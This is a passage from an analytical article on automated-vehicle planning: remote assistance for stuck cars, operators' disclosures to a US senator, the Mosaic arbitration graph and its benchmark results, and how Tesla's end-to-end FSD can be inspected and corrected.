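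Standing still is also a poor sign of being stuck. A car in a traffic jam may easily stand for 25 seconds and trigger an unnecessary call. Teleoperation then holds the car in place until an operator releases it, so when the queue moves off, the car blocks the lane even though Follow Lane could have driven on. Le Large and colleagues suggest a longer threshold in jams and at traffic lights, but leave such refinements out of their work. The condition can also miss a stuck car if it creeps forward a little every 20 seconds.

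### Driving through an obstacle

In the manhole scene, the operator has to be right, because after the edit the planner produces a trajectory straight through something the perception software still reports as an obstacle. The new limit stays in force until the operator hands back control, even if the scene changes.

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on the teleoperation study in Munich, single out this situation in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. They call human help "remote assistance" if the car's software processes it while sensing or planning, and "remote driving" only if it goes directly to the controllers or actuators. By this definition the Karlsruhe operator is an assistant, who would not normally need to watch the car. But if the operator's input can make the software ignore an object it has detected, the car can no longer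 be relied on to avoid a collision there, so Shi and colleagues require continuous monitoring. The Karlsruhe design meets this requirement, but one manhole cover took up 17 seconds of the operator's time.

A verifier like the one Orzechowski tested would be the obvious safeguard, but it would presumably reject any trajectory through a detected obstacle, including the one the operator wants, because it would use the same environment model and the operator has changed only the planner's limits. If the verifier also checked traffic rules, it could reject the detour over the shoulder.

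Developers could instead let the operator delete the manhole cover from the environment model. The planner and verifier would then both ignore it, and the verifier could still reject the trajectory if a cyclist appeared. However, if the operator deleted a real obstacle by mistake, both would ignore that too. Le Large and colleagues leave to later work how to verify such trajectories and what to do when the scene changes after the operator's edit. Their evidence consists of two staged scenes with a stationary obstacle and an operator who judged correctly.

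### Studies with operators

In 2025 the two universities were still building the concept into their own driving systems and planned to test it later on real roads and with human operators. The later studies from KIT took place in a laboratory. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml showed 18 participants films of six traffic situations in which a car supposedly needed help. The participants either marked the obstacle as free, static or moving, drew a path, or set waypoints. Marking the obstacle took 28 seconds on average, drawing a path 34 and setting waypoints 36, but the differences were not statistically significant. They rated marking as the least work, at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 21, compared with 6.9 for drawing and 6.2 for waypoints.

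In a second experiment, reported in *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles* (Nick, Lamesic and Deml, 2026), 35 people, mostly students, either chose among plans generated by the system or drew a path. The researchers found no significant difference in usability. According to the study's poster, choosing took about 17 seconds and drawing about 20.

These times suggest that the 26 seconds the simulated operator took to send a new limit are realistic. But neither experiment tested whether the participants' decisions were right, and the paper on the second lists decision quality as future work. Decision quality matters more for oversight than speed does, because an interface that makes it easy to mark an obstacle as free also makes it easy to do so wrongly. In the first experiment no car reacted to the input, so a wrong answer had no visible result.

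In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 participants up to four requests at a time from cars at roadworks. The participants clearly preferred planning a path to setting waypoints or guiding the trajectory. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) did use full-scale vehicles, on a circuit about 40 metres long, but its 18 participants drove them remotely by direct control.

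### What driverless services disclose

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Their replies describe these powers:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice to a truck that requests it | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre or approve one that the vehicle proposes | No |
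| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited input in unusual situations | No |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | No, but a tool exists for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or move the car a short distance | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

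In most of these arrangements, as in the Karlsruhe design, the person contributes to the plan and the car carries it out. They differ from that design in who makes the final decision. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that the truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so, and the other companies give similar assurances. In its reply, Waymo mentions a car that delayed a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car also keeps control while it waits for an answer, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before one arrives. A Waymo car in a traffic jam could therefore drive on when the queue moves, whereas the Karlsruhe car would have to wait for its operator.

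Motional's reply describes the closest match, in which the car stops and sends a proposed plan for approval. It also reports that about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Both Karlsruhe scenes involve obstacles of this kind.

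None of the seven companies would reveal how often remote staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo reasonably argues that the number of requests is not a useful measure, since its cars resolve most of them without help. Markey also asked what share of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan, but Waymo withheld that figure too, calling it a trade secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the driving depends on human judgement. A California law will expand what companies must report from July 2028 and regulate where remote drivers are located and how they are licensed, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

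Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). This is enough as long as the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left groups of Waymo cars standing at junctions, and the surge in requests overwhelmed the remote staff, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. The Karlsruhe procedure would make such a surge worse, because it occupied the operator for 47 seconds from request to hand-back. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once, 70 operators working at that speed would need about 11 minutes to reach them all.

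One incident tests the assurance that a car will disregard bad advice. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

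Markey's office concludes that the assurance is doubtful, and the incident does show its limits. A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist there. But when it sends a question because its own evidence is unclear, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer. The operator in the Karlsruhe manhole cover case gave the same kind of answer, and the car could not check that one either.

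## Mosaic: a learned and a rule-based planner under one arbitrator

A trained network, like a remote operator, can serve as a behaviour component. In *Mosaic*, published in April 2026, Nick Le Large, Marlon Steiner and colleagues at KIT put a largely learned planner and a rule-based one into the same arbitration graph. An arbitrator chooses between the planners' trajectories about ten times a second. The graph scored higher than either planner alone on nuPlan and interPlan, two public closed-loop benchmarks.

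### How the benchmarks score a drive

nuPlan takes its scenes from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe how it works. The simulator recreates a recorded scene, and the planner drives through it for 15 seconds. In the non-reactive version, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In the reactive version, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

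Each run earns between 0 and 100 points for progress, time to collision, compliance with the speed limit, and comfort. An at-fault collision with another vehicle reduces the score to zero. The standard selection, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, totalling about 4.7 hours of driving.

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) introduced the interPlan benchmark because a planner that cannot change lanes had come close to a perfect score on nuPlan. They added parked vehicles, roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, or moved the destination so that the car had to change lanes. The benchmark has eight types of scenario, with ten scenarios of each type. A car that gets stuck in front of an obstacle scores zero.

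### PDM-Closed and the surprise of 2023

The planner that cannot change lanes is PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues developed. It builds on the IDM formula for the car's acceleration:

dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead, s* the safety margin, a the highest acceleration, and δ an exponent the developers choose. On an empty road, the car accelerates until it approaches v₀. As s shrinks towards s*, the last term cancels the acceleration.

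PDM-Closed applies the formula with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. It combines each speed with three paths: the centre line of the lane and parallel lines one metre to either side. This gives 15 proposals. The planner assumes that other road users keep their current speed and direction, simulates four seconds of each proposal, and takes the one with the highest score.

On Val14, PDM-Closed scored 92 in reactive and 93 in non-reactive traffic, while the best learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested scored 72 and 73. Plain IDM, which is more than twenty years old, also outscored the learned planner, with 77 and 76. The learned planners predicted a human driver's path better, but their errors compounded when they controlled the car. A version of PDM with a learned addition won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams.

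Learned planners have since caught up. *CaRL* (2025) reports scores of 91.3 in non-reactive and 90.6 in reactive traffic for a planner trained by reinforcement learning. *Mosaic* lists a reactive score of 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW is a closed-source planner that learned entirely by playing against copies of itself in simulation.

The reactive test may even favour PDM-Closed, because the surrounding vehicles use the same formula as its proposals. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, raises this concern about plain IDM. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the formula-driven vehicles with more realistic, learned ones, and the scores of rule-based planners and a hybrid fall. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues used the original traffic, so their reactive results could have the same bias.

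### FlowDrive*, a network with rules attached

The other planner comes from Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025), in *FlowDrive*, all of whom also worked on Mosaic. FlowDrive turns random noise into a trajectory. For each training example, the software takes a human driver's trajectory x and a random one z, and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t) · z + t · x

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the human trajectory at t = 1. The network receives the mixture and the scene, and learns to output the difference x − z, the direction from noise to human driving. On the road, it starts from fresh noise and follows the learned direction in eight steps. Different noise can lead to different trajectories, so the same network might stay behind a van in one attempt and overtake it in another.

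No part of this calculation corresponds to a reason such as "the gap is too short", which also makes the network hard to correct. In a million training scenes, about 350,000 showed a stationary car and roughly one showed a lane change behind another vehicle. Showing the network rare types of scene more often, an obvious remedy, lowered its reactive score from 81.9 to 80.1. Wang and colleagues then sorted the human trajectories into 20 groups by shape and showed rare shapes more often, which raised the score to 85.4. They had to retrain and retest the network to find out which remedy worked.

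FlowDrive* is a hybrid version of FlowDrive that shifts the unfinished trajectory sideways halfway through the eight steps and lets the network complete it. Repeating this with different shifts produces 30 candidates. The software smooths them and enforces the speed limit, because the human drivers in the data often broke it. The rule-based scorer from PDM-Closed then picks the best one.

These additions raise the reactive score from 85.4 to 93.0, so much of the strength of Mosaic's learned component comes from rules. The learned and rule-based components generate trajectories in very different ways but use the same scorer to evaluate them.

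### One time step

The graph has three behaviour components and two arbitrators:

- Mosaic (priority)
  1. Composer (cost): FlowDrive*, PDM-Closed
  2. Emergency Stop

In each time step, the software does the following:

1. Both planners propose a trajectory.
2. A shared verifier assumes that all other road users keep their speed and direction. It rejects a trajectory if the car would cause a collision within two seconds.
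3. Composer scores the remaining trajectories and chooses the one with the higher score.
4. If the verifier has rejected both, Composer is inapplicable and Emergency Stop brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared.

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues switched off the planners' own emergency checks, so only the verifier can trigger emergency braking. It is far more lenient than the safety check in Orzechowski's experiments, which allowed for the worst that other road users might do. Mosaic's verifier treats a car waiting in a side road as a fixed obstacle until the car starts to move. PDM-Closed uses the same forecast to rank its proposals, so one wrong prediction can cause errors in the planner and the verifier at the same time.

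The researchers deliberately kept the verifier simple and note that a stronger one would fit the same interface. But a stronger verifier would probably reject more trajectories, and they did not test how much of Mosaic's score would remain.

### The scoring formula

Composer gives each trajectory that passes the check a score between 0 and 1:

S = S_coll · S_driv · S_dir · G_prog · S_perf

| Term | Value |
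|---|---|
| S_coll (collision) | 1 minus the largest share of the car's area that overlaps another object in an at-fault collision, but at least 0.5 for stationary obstacles |
| S_driv (drivable area) | The share of simulated positions inside the drivable area |
| S_dir (direction) | 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on the longest distance driven against the traffic |
| G_prog (progress gate) | The distance covered, as a share of the distance expected at the current speed, divided by 0.2 and capped at 1 |
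| S_perf (performance) | A weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort |

The weights are 5 for progress, 7 for time to collision and 2 for comfort:

S_perf = (5 · S_prog + 7 · S_ttc + 2 · S_comf) / 14

S_ttc is the time to the earliest predicted collision divided by three seconds, and at most 1.

In an invented example, the car is again behind the slow delivery van. PDM-Closed proposes staying behind it, and FlowDrive* proposes overtaking. All terms outside S_perf are 1.

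| | Stay behind (PDM-Closed) | Overtake (FlowDrive*) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Time to collision | 3 seconds or more: 1.0 | 2.4 seconds: 0.8 |
| Comfort | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score | (2.5 + 7 + 2) / 14 = 0.82 | (4.5 + 5.6 + 2) / 14 = 0.86 |

The car overtakes. If a tenth of the simulated positions on the overtaking path were outside the drivable area, S_driv would be 0.9 and the score for overtaking would fall to 0.78, so the car would stay behind the van.

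A reader can work out some consequences of the scoring weights before the car drives. For example, within the three-second range, losing one second of time to collision lowers the score about as much as losing 47 percentage points of progress, since 7 · ⅓ ≈ 5 · 0.47.

The score does not reliably rule out unsafe trajectories, because a predicted collision rarely makes S_coll zero. The researchers write that an unsafe trajectory is never preferred, since a zero in any of the three safety terms makes the whole score zero. But if the car is predicted to overlap another vehicle by a tenth of its own area in three seconds, the trajectory passes the verifier's two-second check and S_coll is still 0.9. Driving into a parked car lowers S_coll to no less than 0.5. The hard limit is therefore in the verifier, which would usually catch such a trajectory once the collision was less than two seconds away.

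### Results

| Planner | nuPlan, non-reactive | nuPlan, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive, network only | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive* | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

Mosaic scores about one point higher than the better of its two planners on nuPlan, which is a large gain for a benchmark where scores are already close to the maximum. On interPlan, it scores ten points higher. Mosaic uses both planners without retraining them and takes 2.0 seconds of computing time per scenario, compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive* alone.

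Le Large, Steiner and colleagues also took the system apart to see where the gain on nuPlan came from:

| Version (nuPlan, reactive) | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive* with its own check | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
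| FlowDrive* with the shared check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Mosaic | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The shared check cuts collisions from 40 to 16. With a single planner, it leaves 15 or 17, depending on the planner, and the researchers attribute these small differences to chance. Adding a second planner therefore does not prevent collisions, but it raises the score and reduces the number of scenarios that end with zero points, for example because the car gets stuck or leaves the road.

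### A stricter check and harder braking

The fall from 25 collisions to 16 may not be a benefit of the arbitration graph, because the shared check is also stricter than the planners' own checks, which it replaced. Those checks work only below 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and brake at 4.05 metres per second squared. The shared check works at every speed and brakes almost twice as hard.

A stationary obstacle shows how much the braking matters. If the check detects the collision two seconds ahead, the obstacle is 2v metres away. A car that brakes at b metres per second squared needs v²/2b metres to stop, so it stops in time if

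v²/2b ≤ 2v, or v ≤ 4b.

At 4.05 metres per second squared, this works up to 16 metres per second (58 km/h), and at 8 metres per second squared, up to 32 metres per second (115 km/h). The researchers attribute the safety gain to the stronger check and brake. They did not test the two changes separately, and a team could make both in a single planner without an arbitration graph. The graph adds one check for every planner and a record of which trajectory that check rejected and why.

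They also examined the 16 remaining collisions and found that the arbitrators had caused none of them. In their judgement, five scenarios began in or just before an unavoidable collision. Five others involved unstable detections or nonexistent objects, and in two, the benchmark assigned fault to the wrong vehicle. The constant-speed forecast and noise in the recorded data caused the other four.

Developers who inspect their own system's crashes have an incentive to blame the benchmark, but Hallgarten and colleagues had already found similar faults in it. They classed 20 of the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60 as simulation failures. If the same 12 faulty scenarios are among the original planners' 25 collisions, avoidable collisions fell from 13 to 4, a better result than the headline figure suggests.

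Mosaic also provides rare data on how independent two planners really are. PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive* in 0.37%. If these failures were independent, both would fail together in

0.0045 · 0.0037 = 0.0017% of steps,

or about 3 of the 166,806. In fact, both failed in 197. Some of this is to be expected, since dangerous moments are hard for any planner and last for several steps, but the shared forecast probably contributes too. When one planner failed, the other still had a valid trajectory in about five cases out of six. A developer who assumed independence would have expected this in almost every case.

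All these tests use nuPlan's object data directly, without a perception system. Look suggests that an explicit collision check could also help learned planners that rely on imperfect perception. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) offers some support. When a layer that refines and checks trajectories was added to an end-to-end policy called VAD, collisions on 220 routes fell from 117 to 97. On a subset of 36 routes, removing the layer's feasibility test raised collisions from 10 to 17. Removing the term that rewards progress lowered collisions from 10 to 2, but also cut completed routes from 22 to 15.

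### A score modelled on the benchmark's

PDM-Closed ranks its proposals by a score that closely resembles nuPlan's metric, as its developers acknowledge. FlowDrive* uses the same scorer for its 30 candidates, and Composer's formula is also modelled on the metric. Mosaic therefore selects trajectories twice using scores close to the metric it is tested on. A high score could mean that Mosaic drives well or that its selection method suits the benchmark.

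The researchers reply that Composer relies on predictions, while the benchmark uses what actually happened, and that their terms are graded, while the benchmark's are often pass or fail. When they halved and doubled the weights for progress and time to collision, the reactive score stayed between 93.85 and 94.18. Even the lowest score was above the 93.37 of FlowDrive* with the shared check. This is good evidence that the exact weights do not matter much, but it does not answer the objection about resemblance, because every version contained the same terms.

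In Look's experiments, the best textbook planner on nuPlan ranks trajectories by its own cost function and scored 90.4 in reactive traffic, two points below PDM-Closed. A planner can therefore score high without imitating the metric, but the two-point gap is larger than Mosaic's lead over FlowDrive*.

In 4 of the 14 scenario types, Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points lower than the better of its two planners under the same check: following another vehicle, changing lanes, starting a right turn and driving fast. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues explain that one planner is consistently stronger in these situations and the arbitrator sometimes switches to the weaker one. The published formula has no hysteresis to prevent this.

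PDM-Closed had the best result in the lane-changing scenarios, although it cannot change lanes. The name of a scenario type is a poor guide to what a planner has to be able to do. Hallgarten and colleagues looked at lane-change scenarios in which PDM-Closed did poorly and found that the human driver had changed lanes even though the route did not require it.

### Eighty scenarios

The researchers regard the ten-point gain on interPlan as the clearest evidence for their approach, because the scenarios differ from those the planners were made for. With only ten scenarios per type, the details matter:

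| Scenario type | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive* | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18.12 | 17.85 | 17.85 |
| Overtake a parked vehicle | 9.19 | 26.63 | 26.85 |
| Avoid crashed cars | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.80 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62.26 | 68.02 | 65.08 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 61.20 | 41.00 | 62.01 |
| Lane change, dense traffic | 61.72 | 38.62 | 63.02 |
| Nudge around a parked vehicle | 73.76 | 82.40 | 81.51 |
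| Jaywalking pedestrian | 53.63 | 78.42 | 86.16 |

Picking the better planner for each scenario type in advance would have given an average of 49.6, so about half of Mosaic's gain comes from using each planner where it is generally stronger. Most of the rest comes from the crashed cars, where each planner scores zero on its own. Presumably one planner sometimes steered the car into a position from which the other could continue. The 29.80 could have come from as few as three successful drives, because a single scenario can contribute at most 100 points.

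The lane-change scores need similar caution. PDM-Closed never reaches the required lane, yet it earns about 62 points in each lane-change type for driving safely and comfortably. Mosaic scores between 62 and 65, so it probably missed most of the lane changes too. It scores much higher than FlowDrive* in medium and dense traffic, but apparently because it stays in its lane.

A planner that can change lanes does much better. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extends PDM-Closed into RAD, a rule-based planner that considers neighbouring lanes and looks for new paths at every time step. When the road is blocked, RAD also relaxes the penalties for leaving the drivable area or driving against the traffic. It scored 72 on interPlan, and 74 when combined with a language model. On Val14, both versions scored about 92.3 in reactive traffic, below Mosaic. Ghosh and colleagues conclude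 that many supposedly hard scenarios require better lane changing rather than a deeper understanding of traffic.

Not all published interPlan scores are comparable. Wang and colleagues give 24.71 for the learned planner Diffusion Planner, while Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give 52.90 for the same planner in *GRID-Planner* and 57.25 for their own. Ghosh and colleagues report 25 for Diffusion Planner and 42 for PDM-Closed, which agrees with the figures from Karlsruhe, so their score of 72 is probably comparable with Mosaic's 54.

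On interPlan, adding a missing ability helped more than combining two planners that lacked it or used it badly. The two approaches could be combined by making RAD another component under Composer. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues designed the interface to allow such additions but left graphs with more than two planners to future work.

### What the log explains

Mosaic's log shows which planner proposed the chosen trajectory, the terms of both scores, and whether the verifier rejected anything. PDM-Closed scored higher in 28.8% of time steps, and FlowDrive*, the learned planner, scored higher in 18.6%. The scores were equal in the remaining 52.6%, as they would be if both planners proposed waiting at a red light, and FlowDrive* won these ties by default. It therefore supplied the trajectory about 71% of the time, mostly because of the developers' preset tie-breaking rule.

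The default is easy to see and reverse. But as with the soccer robots' learned skills, the log doesn't show why the network produced a particular trajectory. Developers could record the scores of the 30 candidates inside FlowDrive*, but these would explain only why one candidate was chosen over the other 29.

Mosaic's graph also reveals less about the car's behaviour than a graph with one component per manoeuvre, like Bertha's. Each Mosaic planner handles the whole driving task, so the name of the active component does not identify the manoeuvre. The invocation conditions hardly restrict when either planner can run, because both are meant to drive everywhere. This leaves only the verifier and the scoring formula for working out in advance what the car will not do.

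Developers can still correct a good deal without retraining. They can tighten the verifier, change a weight, or add an invocation condition that keeps FlowDrive* out of construction zones. Each change is visible in the code and affects only which trajectory is selected. These changes cannot make the network propose a better trajectory, so where neither planner offers a good one, the most they can do is make the car stop.

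### A learned arbiter

The opposite arrangement has readable components and a trained network that decides between them. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, tested it on a simulated miniature racing car. One controller steers towards a point on a precomputed racing line, and the other steers towards free space in the laser scan. Thirty times a second, the network outputs a number α between 0 and 1, and the car carries out the blend

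u = (1 − α) · u_line + α · u_gap

where each u consists of a steering angle and a speed.

The formula always gives a command between those of the two controllers, but a command between two good ones can be bad. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and one controller steers 10 degrees right and the other 10 degrees left. With α = 0.5, the car drives straight into the obstacle. Mosaic cannot do this, because it checks one planner's trajectory and then carries it out unchanged. The racing car instead has a monitor that stops it if the space ahead becomes too small or the sensor data too old.

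The racing car's log records α and both controllers' commands, so an engineer can calculate exactly how the commands were blended. But the engineer can't tell from the log why the network produced that value of α. After a crash, the engineer might find that both controllers had behaved correctly and that nobody had designed the command the car carried out.

Elgouhary and El-Wakeel argue that fixed thresholds cope badly with faulty sensor data, which can make a car start a manoeuvre too early or switch back and forth. This is a fair objection to arbitration graphs, whose conditions consist largely of thresholds. In their test, a car had to overtake a slower one. With normal sensor data, the learned arbiter succeeded in all ten runs, and a planner that searches through possible steering angles succeeded in nine. When they added noise, delays, missing scans and false obstacles, the learned arbiter's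 success rate fell more slowly than the planner's. However, they tested only one overtaking scenario and did not compare the learned arbiter with one that uses thresholds, so they did not test their objection.

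## Tesla's end-to-end driving system: what can be seen, investigated and corrected

Mosaic's network only proposes trajectories, and human-readable rules choose between them. In Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the network also makes the choice. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads while a driver watches, ready to take over. According to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, describes FSD as an end-to-end neural network that uses only cameras, without radar, laser scanners or high-definition maps.

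Tesla began sending FSD version 15 to a first group of US customers on 21 November 2026, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a wide release for December. The driver still has to watch the road at all times (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026). Elluswamy expects the first customers' cars to join Tesla's robotaxi service around the second quarter of 2027. According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, FSD moved to end-to-end networks with version 12. Musk says version 15 has about ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, as the version it replaces.

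### Judgements that are hard to write as rules

Elluswamy said in a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that Tesla used to prefer a modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug". But the company found it very difficult to turn human values into code.

In one of Elluswamy's examples, a car can drive through a large puddle or go around it by briefly entering the empty oncoming lane. Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that a network trained on human driving learns what humans value, according to Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. To write the choice as a rule, a developer would need one penalty for splashing through water and another for crossing the line, and both would depend on the depth of the puddle and the view ahead. The Karlsruhe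 researchers faced a small version of this problem with their penalties for lane changes.

Human driving is an imperfect source of values, though, because a network that copies people also learns behaviour they would not defend if asked. The drivers in FlowDrive's training data, for example, often broke the speed limit.

The other argument for end-to-end training is that the network can learn to pass on whatever information helps it drive. Elluswamy mentions animals on the road, some of which intend to cross and others to stay put. In a modular chain, the environment model would need a field for this intention. Orzechowski grants learned systems a related advantage, that they implicitly account for uncertainty about the situation.

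### How the network learns what to pass on

Tesla has disclosed little about its exact training method. The basic technique for learning from human drivers is imitation learning. Developers collect observations oᵢ, such as a few seconds of camera images, together with the action aᵢ that the driver took. For each observation, the network π with parameters θ proposes an action. Training reduces the average error over all N examples,

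L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ |π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ|²

by repeatedly moving every parameter a small step η in the direction that lowers the error:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

The early layers, with parameters φ, turn the images into internal features h. The later layers turn h into an action a. By the chain rule, the early parameters affect the error as follows:

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂h · ∂h/∂φ

Training therefore also uses errors in steering or braking to adjust the layers that process the images. Suppose the recorded drivers slow down for vans with their hazard lights on. A network that ignores the lights makes larger errors, so training adjusts φ until the features h contain information about the lights, without an engineer having to add a field for them.

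This is a good argument for training the parts together, but it doesn't rule out readable intermediate outputs, since developers can train a network to produce an object list as well as an action. The argument also assumes that the recordings contain enough vans with hazard lights.

### Why no line of code contains the lane change

The program code of such a network specifies how many layers it has and how they combine numbers. The network computes a trajectory from the camera images and all its parameters, and a lane change is a trajectory that crosses a lane marking. In Bertha's graph, by contrast, a developer can open the lane-change component and read the minimum distance to the car behind.

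A developer can still measure how an end-to-end policy behaves. In the scene with the slow delivery van, the developer could replay the recording with the car behind at 20 metres, then 19, and so on, and note the distance at which the policy stops changing lanes. That distance might be 14 metres by day and 9 metres at dusk. These figures would describe only the replayed scenes, and the policy could behave differently in the rain. A threshold in an arbitration graph's invocation condition, however, applies in every scene that the environment model represents correctly.

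End-to-end driving can still include fixed limits. Version 15 has a Bike Rack Mode for cars with a rack on the towbar. In this mode, FSD doesn't reverse and pulls over near the destination. An owner knows this before setting off, just as a reader of an arbitration graph knows that Parking cannot start while the car is moving fast.

### Causal confusion

A policy can copy the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the human driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, and it will predict the recorded actions very well. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake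 for the pedestrian, so in this example it drives better with less information.

The researchers tested the effect in video games by drawing the player's previous action on the screen as a number. Policies trained with and without the number both predicted the player's actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. When they played the games, the policies trained with the number needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. To address this, the researchers trained policies that could use different subsets of the inputs, then found the right subset by asking an expert or letting the policies play.

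A driving policy can learn the same shortcut without any light on the dashboard. A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light and makes ten decisions a second decides to stay 299 times and to go once. A policy that always repeats its last action gets 299 of the 300 decisions right, or 99.7%, but never moves off. This fault barely raises the average error over recordings, although any passenger would notice it.

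*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* cites a finding that open-loop scores hardly changed without perception input, which suggests that causal confusion persists in research models. Planners that mostly continued the car's own recent motion would produce this result. In Look's closed-loop test, UniAD hit a car it had detected, but the planner may simply have been weak rather than causally confused. Neither result shows how often FSD makes this kind of mistake, because outsiders cannot run the same experiments on Tesla's network.

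### Looking inside the network

Suppose an end-to-end policy stayed behind the van, and its developers want to know whether the car approaching in the left lane was the reason.

Engineers can start with decoded outputs, which additional layers produce by turning the network's internal features into objects, lanes or traffic lights that a person can recognise. According to Merritt's summary of a talk by Elluswamy, Tesla can prompt its network for such data when debugging. If the other car appears in the decoded output, the network had the information but may not have used it, as happened with UniAD. If the car is missing, the decoder may have failed to show something that influenced the driving.

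A probe is a small classifier that developers train afterwards on the features h, for example to estimate the probability that a car is approaching from behind:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and w and b are the probe's parameters. Developers can use a probe to look for things the network was never trained to display, such as hazard lights. If the probe works on new recordings, the information is present in h, but this doesn't show whether the later layers use it.

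Saliency maps address use more directly. They colour each pixel xᵢ by how strongly a tiny change in it would alter the output y, usually by the size of the derivative |∂y/∂xᵢ|. A bright patch on the approaching car means that the output is sensitive to those pixels. But a dark patch can mislead. If y is a probability of the form σ(z), the derivative contains the factor

y · (1 − y)

which is 0.25 when the network is undecided at y = 0.5 and about 0.001 when it is almost certain at y = 0.999. The map can therefore be darkest where the evidence was overwhelming, because no tiny change in the pixels would have altered the decision.

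To test a suspected cause, the developers have to change it, for example by removing the approaching car from the recording and running the policy again. If the policy now changes lanes, the car had kept it from doing so in that scene. This is the strongest of the available methods, and it resembles the remedy of de Haan and colleagues, who also let their policies act before trusting them. Its weakness is that the editing may leave the car's shadow or the light from its headlights on the wet road, and the policy may react to these. The result for one scene also may not hold in others.

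If an arbitration graph logged the gap, investigators could answer this particular question directly from the log, although the graph's components can contain networks that need the same methods.

### Reality View

Drivers can see what FSD detects and plans only on the car's screen. Earlier versions of FSD used simple computer graphics to show the cars, lanes and objects the software had detected. Version 15 replaces these with Reality View, a realistic generated video of the surroundings as seen from above the car. Tesla says the same network that drives the car also generates the video. Arrows show FSD's planned turns, and pins show its planned parking spots.

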